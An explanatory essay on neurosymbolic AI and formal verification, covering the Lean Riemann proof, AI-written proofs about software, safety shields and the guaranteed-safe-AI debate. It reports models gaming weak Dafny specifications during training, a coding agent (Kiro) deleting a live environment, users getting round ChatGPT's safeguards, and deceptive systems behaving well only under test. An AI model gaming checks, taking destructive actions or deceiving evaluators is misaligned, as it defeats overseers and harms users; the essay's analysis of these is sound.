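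A specialist could conceivably read 76,000 lines, but Lean code is a poor way to learn an argument. It gives every step the same prominence, whether it's a new idea or routine algebra. Rubinstein has therefore been writing an account in the style of classical number theory, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The second version, from November 22, is 265 pages long and covers only the original hypothesis. It derives the hypothesis from three ingredients:

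- an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes, which Rubinstein calls the main inequality
- two estimates for Dirichlet characters, the repeating sequences of numbers from which mathematicians build Dirichlet L-functions

The draft proves the two estimates from published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. If the draft were the only evidence, the Riemann hypothesis would still be open. The draft is still useful as a guide to a proof that Lean has already checked, because a reader can see how the argument fits together and which parts still need explaining.

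Taylor thinks that formalizing a theorem by hand, to Mathlib's standard, may give the deepest understanding of it, because the person has to find the best way to state the theorem and the most efficient way to prove it. When an AI model writes the code, the person gets the certificate but misses out on that work. Taylor still finds the certificate useful for long papers. A paper on differential equations, for example, may have five or six separate parts that all have to be right, and verifying each part as it's finished lets the author take more risks with the next one.

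### Whether logic inside a network makes it interpretable

Advocates of tight coupling hope for answers that are understandable as well as correct. Marra and colleagues describe hybrids such as DeepProbLog as typically "interpretable by design", but only if the symbolic reasoning is not too complex and the symbols mean the same thing in the network as in the rules. Every prediction then passes through a small set of named symbols, and a person can see which of them led to the answer.

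The Riemann proof shows why the limit on complexity matters. Anyone can look up any step and the rule that justifies it, but the proof has far too many steps to serve as an explanation for a human reader. A hybrid can have the same problem on a smaller scale. To calculate the probability that two two-digit numbers add up to 63, DeepProbLog's program has to consider 64 pairs, from 0 + 63 to 63 + 0. For two four-digit numbers that add up to 6,300, there are 6,301 pairs. The program can show a user the most probable pair, which is easy to read, but the probability it reports comes from all of them.

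If a network's symbols don't mean what they are supposed to mean, as happens when it has learned a reasoning shortcut, the trace from symbols to answer can be wrong even if it is short and clear.

Even if both conditions hold, the trace explains only what the rules did. If a network misreads a 7 as a 1, the trace doesn't show which pen strokes led to that reading, or whether the network will misread the next 7. Marra and colleagues suggest other methods for explaining the network, such as identifying the circuits inside it that carry out a computation. Researchers use the same methods on ordinary networks, so the logic offers no particular advantage here.

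A trace therefore explains more when the symbolic component, rather than the neural network, does the difficult part of the task. In digit addition, almost all the difficulty is in reading the images, and the trace covers only the sum, which needs no explanation. The trace would be much more informative if a hybrid read typed tax forms, which is the easy part, and applied hundreds of tax rules to them.

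A language model that writes a Lean proof is no easier to understand than a network that reads digits, and nobody can say exactly how Claude came up with the steps of the Riemann proof. This doesn't affect whether the proof is correct, because Lean's kernel checks every step regardless of where it came from. DeepProbLog has no comparable way to check that an image shows a 7.

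## How far formal checking reaches outside mathematics

Lean can check a proof because mathematicians have formally defined every term in it, many of them in Mathlib. Nobody has a formal definition of a handwritten 7, let alone of a correct diagnosis or a fair contract. A lot of useful work falls between these cases, and researchers disagree about how much of it a formal checker can check.

### What the Riemann proof relied on

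Two days after the release of the Riemann proof, Marcus argued that little of that success would carry over to medicine, business or robotics. His first reason is that Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean and on Mathlib, which contains over two million lines that hundreds or even thousands of people wrote over several years, and medicine has nothing like it. His second is that formal checking, though straightforward in mathematics, is difficult almost everywhere else. Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997, an amazing feat by a special-purpose system that didn't generalize to much else. He also quotes Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone negotiate a contract or work out a corporate tax return.

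Of the two obstacles, a missing library is much easier to overcome, because it can be built with enough work and AI models now write formal libraries quickly. A missing definition is harder, because writing more code does not make "a good deal" precise. Kahn's two examples differ in the same way, since tax law consists largely of written rules and a negotiation depends on what the other side will accept.

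Marcus's argument also applies more to the checker than to the model. OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances without using Lean, so some of its reasoning ability might carry over to fields where no program can check the results.

### Proofs about compiled software

Software is the easiest subject to check formally after mathematics, because a program is already a formal object and the designers of a processor specify what each instruction does.

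In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, published proofs about 123 widely used open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the work as a defense against AI models that can find and exploit bugs. The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Fuzzing finds many bugs, but at a million inputs per second, a fuzzer would need almost nine years to try every possible six-byte input.

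Claude turned these tests into statements about all inputs up to a set size. For each test program, it tried to prove that

$$\text{for every input } x \text{ smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally on } x$$

Exiting normally rules out crashes, failed assertions and memory errors, such as reading the tenth item of a nine-item list. Attackers often exploit memory errors. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved in a few weeks that 239 test programs exit normally, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked the proofs.

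The proofs guarantee only that the code run by the test programs won't crash. An image library that turned every picture upside down would still meet that guarantee. Claude also fixed some bugs, including some that had gone undetected for years, so a proof about a repaired library doesn't protect anyone still using the old version.

The proofs also assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, a model of how Linux behaves, and a RISC-V processor. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, whose instructions are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports what the two companies believe is the first published proof of a complete x86 program running on Linux. Like Anthropic's project, this proof is about the compiled program instead of the source code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

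The usual comparison is with seL4, a small operating-system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) says that verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for about 8,700 lines of C. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the Anthropic project's total as 180 million lines, which would have taken 18,000 person-years at the same rate. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the total at a billion lines. The comparison exaggerates the achievement, because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is much more than showing that it doesn't crash. Even so, a few weeks is a tiny fraction of the time experts would have needed to write proofs about 123 libraries.

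### Proofs that an app keeps its secrets

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious project, in which Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties of the reference code for Signal, the encrypted messaging app. One is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a phone's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become secure again after such a theft.

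The agents worked on the machine code for ARM processors, which most phones use, and wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. The company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), mentions only "over three million". Lean's kernel checks these lines, but people still have to trust about 26,000 other lines, which define the processor's instructions and the security properties. An agent wrote the specifications with human guidance.

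Those 26,000 lines are about 1% the size of Mathlib. This weakens the first part of Marcus's argument, at least for software, because a project can write the definitions it needs without waiting years for a community to build a library. The second part holds up better, because the agents' exact target came from decades of work by cryptographers on what "secure" should mean for a messaging protocol.

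According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the result covers a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not the whole library. A proof about the protocol also cannot protect a message from someone who reads it over the user's shoulder.

### Code that meets the wrong specification

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make formal verification mainstream and said he would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code. A checker rejects bad proofs, but a model can still write useless code that has a valid proof.

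Suppose a developer wants a program that sorts a list and writes this specification in Dafny:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The line that starts with `ensures` requires the items in the output, `b`, to be in increasing order. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no items out of order, so Dafny accepts the program. The developer forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, which takes one more line:

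```
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

Tan found that training encourages models to exploit weak specifications. When Tan rewarded open-source models for programs that Dafny verified, the average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but much of the increase came from programs that met the specification without solving the intended problem. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models correct their code over several rounds, training raised the share of verified programs from 9.7% to 31.1%, a smaller gain but better evidence that models can learn to write verified code.

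Software is harder than mathematics for these methods, partly because the model has to write the program as well as the proof, and partly because there is far less verified code than formal mathematics to learn from. In Tan's Lean experiments, a system that divided tasks into smaller goals and repaired its failed proofs solved 69.2% of a small set of tasks, compared with 46.2% for direct repair with the same model. Results were still weak on tasks from a cryptography library that Signal uses. Only six months later, Google DeepMind published its proofs about Signal, which it produced with a much larger system, so Tan's results are a poor guide to what the best agents can now do.

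Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, choosing the right specification and model becomes the bottleneck. In their example, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked a Claude model to formalize one of the company's software packages and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Writing a formal model forces people and AI models to spell out their assumptions, so it can expose bugs even if the specification is incomplete, but it doesn't establish that the rest of the code is correct. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, so they have an interest in their conclusion, though Tan's experiment supports it.

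### Shields that block forbidden actions

A proof about a program covers everything the program can do. A shield only checks each action that an AI system proposes and blocks the ones that break a rule, so nobody has to prove anything about the network that chooses the actions.

Suppose a delivery robot decides once a second whether to speed up, keep its speed or brake, and the rule is that it must never hit a wall. Let $v$ be its speed in meters per second, $a$ the change in speed over the next second, $b$ the rate at which it can brake, and $d$ the distance to the wall in meters. The shield allows an action only if the robot could still stop in time afterwards:

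$$\left(v + \frac{a}{2}\right) + \frac{(v+a)^2}{2b} \le d$$

The first term is how far the robot travels in the next second, and the second is how far it would then need to stop. If the robot is moving at 2 meters per second, can brake at 2 meters per second squared and is 4 meters from the wall, the shield calculates:

| Action | Next second | Stopping distance | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
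| Speed up by 1 m/s | 2.5 m | 2.25 m | 4.75 m | Block |
| Keep speed | 2 m | 1 m | 3 m | Allow |
| Brake | 1 m | 0 m | 1 m | Allow |

Every allowed action leaves the robot enough room to brake, so if it starts with enough room, it always has a safe option, no matter how poor the network's choices are.

The guarantee doesn't hold if the robot misjudges the distance. If the wall is 2.5 meters away but the sensor reads 4, the shield lets the robot keep its speed. A second later, the robot is half a meter from the wall and needs a meter to stop. A cautious designer could subtract 1.5 meters from every reading, which would leave braking as the only option in this case. The guarantee would then depend on the sensor never being wrong by more than 1.5 meters. If 99.9% of readings met this condition and errors were independent, there would still be a 63% chance of at least one larger error in 1,000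 readings. Not every such error would cause a collision, but the designer could no longer rule one out. Marra and colleagues conclude that uncertain perception may require probabilistic guarantees.

They also warn that looking further ahead can make shielding much harder to compute. With three actions to choose from at each step, 20 decisions give about 3.5 billion possible sequences. The robot avoids this problem because it can always brake. A drone with a low battery has no such fallback, so its shield must calculate whether it can still get home.

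Shields can also work during training, which matters if trial and error would injure someone or break something. A robot that is penalized for collisions has to hit a few walls before it learns to avoid them.

Coding agents need similar protection. Tan describes an incident in late 2025 in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro responded to a routine problem by deleting and recreating a live environment, causing a 13-hour outage of an Amazon service. A shield could have required a person's approval for any such deletion. Perception is less of a problem here than for a robot, because the agent's commands are already text. But the shield has to recognize every way the agent could delete an environment, including through a script that it writes and runs later. An agent that sends emails is even harder to shield, because no formal test can identify a manipulative email.

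### Designing proteins under constraints

Marcus lists biology among the fields where Mathlib would be little use, but some biological requirements can be stated exactly. A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually from a set of 20, and a designer may want to limit its electric charge, fix the amino acids at certain positions or restrict how many different amino acids it contains. A program can check all of these requirements by reading the sequence.

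Marra and colleagues use protein design as an example because networks struggle to satisfy several such constraints at once. If each of five independent constraints held in 10% of a network's designs, only one design in 100,000 would satisfy them all. In the hybrid that Marra and colleagues describe, the network learns from known proteins which amino acids suit each position and each other. Toulbar2, a solver, then searches for the best sequence that obeys the constraints. In simplified form, it solves

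$$\max_x \; \sum_i s_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} s_{ij}(x_i, x_j) \quad \text{subject to the constraints on } x$$

where $x_i$ is the amino acid at position $i$ and the learned scores $s$ measure how well it fits the position and the other amino acids.

An example with just two positions and no scores for pairs shows what the solver adds. Lysine has a charge of +1, glutamate −1 and alanine 0.

| | Lysine | Glutamate | Alanine |
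|---|---|---|---|
| Score in position one | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Score in position two | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The best unconstrained choice is lysine in both positions, which scores 9 but has a charge of +2. If the total charge must be exactly zero, the solver picks lysine–glutamate, which scores 8, over glutamate–lysine (6) and alanine–alanine (4).

The guarantee covers only the constraints, and Marra and colleagues warn that mistaken or overly strict ones can force the design away from the proteins that the network learned from. Laboratory tests still have to show whether the protein folds as intended and does anything useful. So Marcus is right about the question that matters most to a drug company, whether a molecule is safe and effective in patients, but a solver can still rule out many designs not worth testing.

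### Rules for businesses and courts

Companies already write some of their rules in formal languages. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon Web Services, lets developers specify who may do what in an application. Tan reports that Amazon has formally verified Cedar and that Cloudflare and MongoDB use it. Cedar's specification is written in Lean, and Amazon rigorously tests the production software, written in Rust, against it. These tests connect the specification to the running program less securely than the Signal proofs do, because they can miss a case where the two disagree.

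A correct rule engine can't make up for a badly chosen rule. Suppose a store lets clerks approve refunds of up to $100. The software can enforce this exactly, and a solver could confirm that no clerk can approve a single refund of $5,000. But a dishonest clerk could approve 50 refunds of $100. To catch this, someone has to think of the trick and add a rule about the total.

A tax return mixes exact rules with judgments. If the law allows a company to deduct half the cost of a business meal, a program can calculate the deduction and verify that the company applied the rule to every meal. But whether a particular dinner was for business depends on what happened there, so the program has to rely on a person's report. Medicine also has exact rules, such as maximum daily doses. Software can block a prescription that would exceed the maximum, provided the patient's record includes everything they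 have taken.

Contracts pose another difficulty, because the parties sometimes leave terms vague on purpose. Two companies may agree to make "reasonable efforts" because they can't foresee every situation, and they expect a court to decide what was reasonable if they disagree. A formal translation would have to define "reasonable" in advance, which would change the agreement. A checker could still find two clauses that set different delivery dates. Marcus's pessimism about business therefore applies much better to negotiation and judgment than to calculations, permissions and deadlines.

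### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend formal guarantees to AI systems that act in the world at large. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a framework with three parts, and the robot's shield has a simple version of each:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. For the robot, this is the formula for how far it travels and how quickly it stops.
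- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The robot must never hit a wall.
- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. This can be a full proof, a limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that approaches such a limit as the verifier uses more computing power.

Their case for this approach runs roughly as follows:

1. Testing can reveal dangerous behavior but can't show that there is none. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day.
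2. Test results are informative only if real use resembles the tests. A deceptive system might recognize a test and behave well only then, and powerful AI will itself create situations that nobody has tested.
3. Society demands strong evidence of safety from aircraft and nuclear plants, and some AI systems could soon be at least as dangerous.
4. Developers of such systems should therefore have to provide quantitative guarantees, which requires an explicit model of the world.

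They use bridges to show what theory can add to experience. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

The talk *Provably Safe AI* goes further and argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety limits should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. The speaker describes an automated method for converting the algorithm learned by a network trained to add numbers into a Python program. The researchers then proved in Dafny that the program adds any numbers correctly. The program can replace the network, so they didn't have to prove anything about the network itself. But addition has a short algorithm, and there may be no similarly compact program for most of what a frontier model does.

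### Whether anyone can specify the world and harm

The essay *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but it covered only software bugs, and a broken transistor could still have ended the mission. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounted for roughly a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore have cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

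The problem is much harder in biology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest limiting the risk from machines that synthesize DNA, which the essay takes to require predicting what a new virus would do to a person. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect simulation would need data about its starting state. When Google researchers mapped a millionth of a human brain, the result took up 1.4 petabytes. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares the demand to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

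"Harm" is also hard to define. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next, and reasonable people disagree about borderline cases. The same is true of misinformation, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated much of this. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a plan of $n$ steps that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

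$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

This avoids overstating the guarantee, but the guarantee can weaken quickly. With an error rate of one in 10,000 per step, it falls to about 90% after 1,000 steps and 37% after 10,000.

They also argue that an AI can threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can, a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible. But the AI's knowledge might exist only in its weights, where nobody can audit it. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behavior can be both highly accurate and understandable. They suggest requiring a system to be safe for every action people might take within a given range, instead of predicting what they will do. For example, a robot could leave enough room to stop whichever way a pedestrian walked. Such a robot might be so cautious that it never moved in a crowded corridor.

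Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to build such models even if they fall well short of guaranteeing safety.

In place of harm, they propose narrower concepts that are easier to define. A commenter on the essay similarly argues that nobody needs to simulate a human body to build a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain known pathogens. The synthesizer could compare each order with a list, which is an exact task, but this wouldn't protect against a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

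*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) found that these techniques could not yet give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. The proofs of 2026 haven't changed that, because they concern programs running on processors, which engineers designed to follow exact rules. None required a model of a person or a virus. But they do make it more realistic to verify AI-written code and the software that contains an AI system, which is another goal in the *Consensus*. Even the speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes verified software, while denying that it can replace other work on AI safety. A proof might show, for example, that an agent can't send data out of its sandbox except through messages that a person reads first, but it couldn't show that the messages won't persuade that person to let the agent out.

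## How widely the hybrids are used today

Whether hybrids are in wide use depends mostly on what counts as one. Mättas and colleagues count a system only if explicit symbolic operations are directly involved in the network's training or its answers, for instance by checking those answers. Marra and colleagues give no formal definition but include solvers and proof checkers that language models use as tools. Neither paper classifies all five systems below, so the table applies their criteria.

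| System | Mättas and colleagues | Marra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaProof | Yes | Yes (one of their examples) |
| Language model that writes Lean proofs | Yes | Yes (one of their examples) |
| Coding agent that runs the programs it writes | Yes | Probably |
| Chatbot that uses a search engine | No | Unclear |

Even the stricter of the two definitions counts an ordinary coding agent as a hybrid, because the agent writes a program and an interpreter executes it. Coding agents are in everyday use, so hybrids are already mainstream by either definition. But we cannot infer anything from this about the prospects of DeepProbLog, another hybrid, which researchers still test mostly on handwritten digits.

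Chiatti and 16 colleagues use a still broader definition. They include physics-informed neural networks, whose training uses known physical equations, and industrial pipelines that nobody had called neurosymbolic before. All 17 had attended a seminar on practical applications in November 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. The seminar's report, *A Roadmap Towards Practical Applications of Neurosymbolic Learning and Reasoning*, by Thanapalasingam, ten Teije and van Harmelen, records one working group's suggestion that pointing out the neurosymbolic parts of existing applications may be more productive than searching for new ones. This is a reasonable way to explain what the ideas are good for, but it increases the number of hybrids counted without any new adoption.

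### Logic in the products of large companies

One of the simplest hybrids in commercial use makes a language model follow a format. The Dagstuhl participants mention OpenAI's version, which restricts output to JSON, a standard format for structured data. Before the model produces each token, a program works out the set $A$ of tokens that the format allows. It removes all the others and rescales the rest:

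$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)} \;\text{ for } t \in A, \qquad p'(t) = 0 \;\text{ otherwise}$$

Suppose a model is filling in the voltage of a motor, the only legal values are 230 and 400, and each number is a single token. The model gives a probability of 0.5 to 240, 0.3 to 400 and 0.1 to 230. Filtering removes the illegal values and rescales the rest, so 400 now has a probability of 0.75 and 230 has 0.25. The model can no longer output an illegal voltage, but if the customer asked for 230 volts, it will probably output 400.

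This kind of filter meets the stricter definition and needs very little logic. A Dagstuhl working group concluded that "a little logic goes a long way" and that researchers should look for applications that need only simple, easily stated knowledge.

Amazon Web Services sells products with a more powerful logic engine. Byron Cook, who works there, described several at the seminar. Automated Reasoning checks, part of the company's Bedrock Guardrails, analyse a customer's requirements before deployment and then verify outputs while the system runs. Kiro, the coding agent behind the 2025 outage, also helps developers write formal specifications.

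Translation into logic is a weak point of such products, as it was for the language models that reversed "only members may enter". One remedy Cook lists is to translate the same text more than once and test whether the results are logically equivalent. This catches a reversed rule if at least one translation is correct, but not if they all contain the same mistake.

Cook also proposed measuring soundness in "nines", as cloud companies do for reliability. Five nines would mean 99.999% sound. If that allows one wrong approval in 100,000, a service that approves ten million answers a day would approve 100 wrong ones. Lean's kernel is supposed to approve none. A checker that always answered "unknown" would be sound but useless, so a second measure tracks how often the system returns a valid proof.

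The summary of Cook's talk shows that a large company thinks the products are worth selling. It gives no customer numbers, so it doesn't show that many customers rely on them, and Cook has an obvious interest in the products. Two of the tools it mentions, IAM Access Analyzer and S3 Block Public Access, use automated reasoning to help customers control who can reach their data. Neither needs a neural network for this, so they are evidence of demand for formal checking, not for hybrids.

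Laboratories' use of the hybrids in their own training is even harder to measure from outside. Lean's proof checks helped to train AlphaProof and Seed-Prover, but Marra and colleagues give no figures for how much of a general model's training depends on such checks.

### A configuration copilot at Siemens

Siemens has used constraint solvers for decades in its configurators, programs that help engineers specify a product the factory can build. This should be one of the easiest places to introduce a hybrid, because the company has already done the hard part of writing down the rules. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Industrial Configuration* (Valerio, Kogler and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempt to add a language model so that engineers can state requirements in ordinary words.

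In the company's internal evaluations, language models on their own made four kinds of mistake. They invented features, gave real features illegal values, combined parts that couldn't be manufactured together, and proposed valid products that weren't what the user wanted. A solver can prevent the first three but not the fourth, because it checks products only against a formal version of the user's English request.

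Valerio and colleagues compare three ways of combining the two:

- The solver restricts the model while it writes. If the model chooses an electric motor, for example, the solver may require it to specify voltage and torque before going on. They consider this the most mature approach. It needs no retraining and it guarantees a valid configuration, but the repeated exchanges with the solver complicate each request.
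- The solver scores the model's proposals during training. The trained model is much faster because it no longer has to consult the solver, but it only tends to obey the rules. If validity is all that counts, it may also learn to offer every customer the same few valid products, so another language model has to score how well each proposal fits the request.
- The rules become part of the network's training objective. Valerio and colleagues call this impractical for large language models, but they use Logic Tensor Networks in a much smaller network that recommends features based on what earlier customers chose.

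This is close to a direct comparison of loose and tight coupling by people building a product, and it favors loose coupling for the language model. It isn't yet evidence of wide use, since Valerio and colleagues describe industrial-scale application as "in its infancy" and are still running preliminary experiments. Configurators can involve millions of variables and constraints, far more than most academic tests.

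Other manufacturing projects are at a similar stage. Penn State's press release *Researchers building manufacturing AI that can explain reasoning to engineers* describes a system, funded by the US Department of Energy, that connects neural networks to a graph of engineering rules. When it detects porosity (small gas holes) in a picture of a weld, it can follow the graph to a likely cause, such as moving the electrode too fast, and suggest a change for the welder to check. The team is testing it on welds at a small Pennsylvania manufacturer and on rearranging an assembly line at General Motors. In November 2026 this was a research project with two case studies, so the mention of General Motors is not evidence that the company had adopted the system.

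### What holds the academic frameworks back

Most of the 23 researchers at Dagstuhl advocated hybrids, which makes their account of the obstacles more credible. They said the field relies too much on artificial problems such as adding handwritten digits and solving handwritten Sudoku. Real users rarely have a complete set of rules, so they want benchmarks with some rules missing. The researchers also want tests with little training data and with inputs unlike those in training. One working group warned against benchmarks that favour hybrids but leave out what makes the real task hard.

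Maarten Stol, a researcher at the company BrainCreators, proposed programs that generate problems of adjustable difficulty. Adding noise to the labels, for instance, might reverse the ranking of two systems. Knowing this would help a developer more than knowing a single winner, because it would show when each system is worth using.

The software is fragmented too. DeepProbLog, Scallop and DomiKnowS each have their own way of writing down knowledge, so Sinha and colleagues needed 12 programs to compare them on four tasks. ULLER, a Python library under development, would let a programmer write each task once and run it with different systems, which would cut the 12 programs to four. DeepLog, the common foundation from DeepProbLog's creators, handles the calculations at a lower level.

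Better software may not be enough to bring the hybrids into wider use. Pylon, an earlier library for training networks with constraints, had difficulty attracting users despite its capabilities. The Dagstuhl participants worried that researchers would keep reinventing tools that never gain enough users to sustain them, and compared the field to the Semantic Web, a long effort to make web pages readable by reasoning programs.

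Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Cybersecurity* (2025) identifies this as a bottleneck for deployment in a field where the threats keep changing. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, name response delays as another obstacle. Language models should reduce the work of writing rules, as the Dagstuhl participants expect, but people will still have to check that the rules mean what they are supposed to mean.

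The most serious obstacle may be that many developers don't need these methods. In *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2026) acknowledge that neural networks' success has raised doubts about whether hybrids can compete, especially in language and vision. Chiatti and colleagues accept that the lack of formal neurosymbolic methods hasn't held back industry's products. Companies usually build separate modules for each task and connect them, which is quick but gives no guarantee about the whole system.

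Lean's history suggests that adoption depends more on need than on convenience. Writing proofs in Lean used to be very slow, but AI companies adopted it because it could certify proofs that nobody had time to read. The academic frameworks have had no comparable success so far. In robotics, the Dagstuhl report mentions work in which adding constraints raised a success rate from 20% to 40%, but few factories would install a robot that fails 60% of the time.

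### What researchers expect

Surveys of researchers are a poor substitute for figures on use, and the best-known one has often been overstated. AAAI (2025) received 475 responses to a survey for its report on the future of AI research. About 20% of the respondents were students, 67% were mainly affiliated with universities and 19% worked in corporate research. One question asked for the minimum percentage of symbolic techniques needed to reach human-level reasoning. (The report paraphrases the question instead of printing it.)

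| Minimum share of symbolic techniques | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 25% or less | 38.2% |
| At least 50%, but less than 75% | 37.0% |
| 75% or more | 24.8% |

The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported that over 60% of researchers thought a system approaching human-like reasoning must be at least half symbolic. Scientific American wrote that most of those asked wanted a heavy dose of older, symbolic AI. But only slightly more than 55% of respondents answered the questions about reasoning, so the 61.8% who said at least half were about 160 people, or a third of everyone who took the survey. Those who answered were also unusually interested in the subject, since 79% said that reasoning was relevant to their own research.

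It is also unclear what "50% symbolic" means. Nearly all of AlphaProof's training compute went to running neural networks, but only Lean checks whether a proof is valid, so someone could call the system 5% symbolic or 50%. Respondents don't seem to have had theorem provers in mind. Only 23.7% said a process needs a formal system and solver to count as reasoning, and 37.4% said it needs guaranteed correctness.

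The Decoder also reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Someone can believe that and still think a better neural network is what's needed. Both answers date from before general models reached gold-medal level at the IMO without Lean. The survey is decent evidence that many academics thought neural networks lacked something in early 2025, but it provides very little evidence about what companies will use, because respondents weren't asked about that.

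### What a forecaster should count as adoption

A forecaster should define "hybrid" before looking at any numbers. If coding agents count, hybrids have already been adopted and there is little left to forecast. Market forecasts also depend on the definition, because a firm can make its estimate several times larger by including every chatbot that runs code. A vendor's announcement shows that a product exists, but figures for regular use by people outside the group that built it are much better evidence of adoption.

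It also matters how much work the symbolic part does. Imagine a bank whose chatbot answers a million questions a month. It sends 2% of them to a rule engine, which corrects the chatbot's answer in 5% of those cases:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the product contain a logic engine? | Yes |
| Answers that the engine checks | 20,000 (2%) |
| Answers that the engine changes | 1,000 (0.1%) |

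All three measures are accurate, and a press release would probably use the first. The third can understate the engine's value because the thousand corrections might include the most expensive mistakes. The bank should therefore also estimate what those mistakes would have cost. The simplest test is to switch the engine off for a random sample of low-risk questions and see how much worse the answers get.

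Loose and tight coupling need separate forecasts. For loose coupling, forecasters could estimate what share of AI-written code comes with a machine-checked proof, or how many customers pay for a product that checks answers against formal rules. The threshold for tight coupling can be much lower, because even one widely used product whose network learned through logic would be notable. Siemens's recommender could become an example if the company puts it into regular service and engineers outside the research team keep using it.
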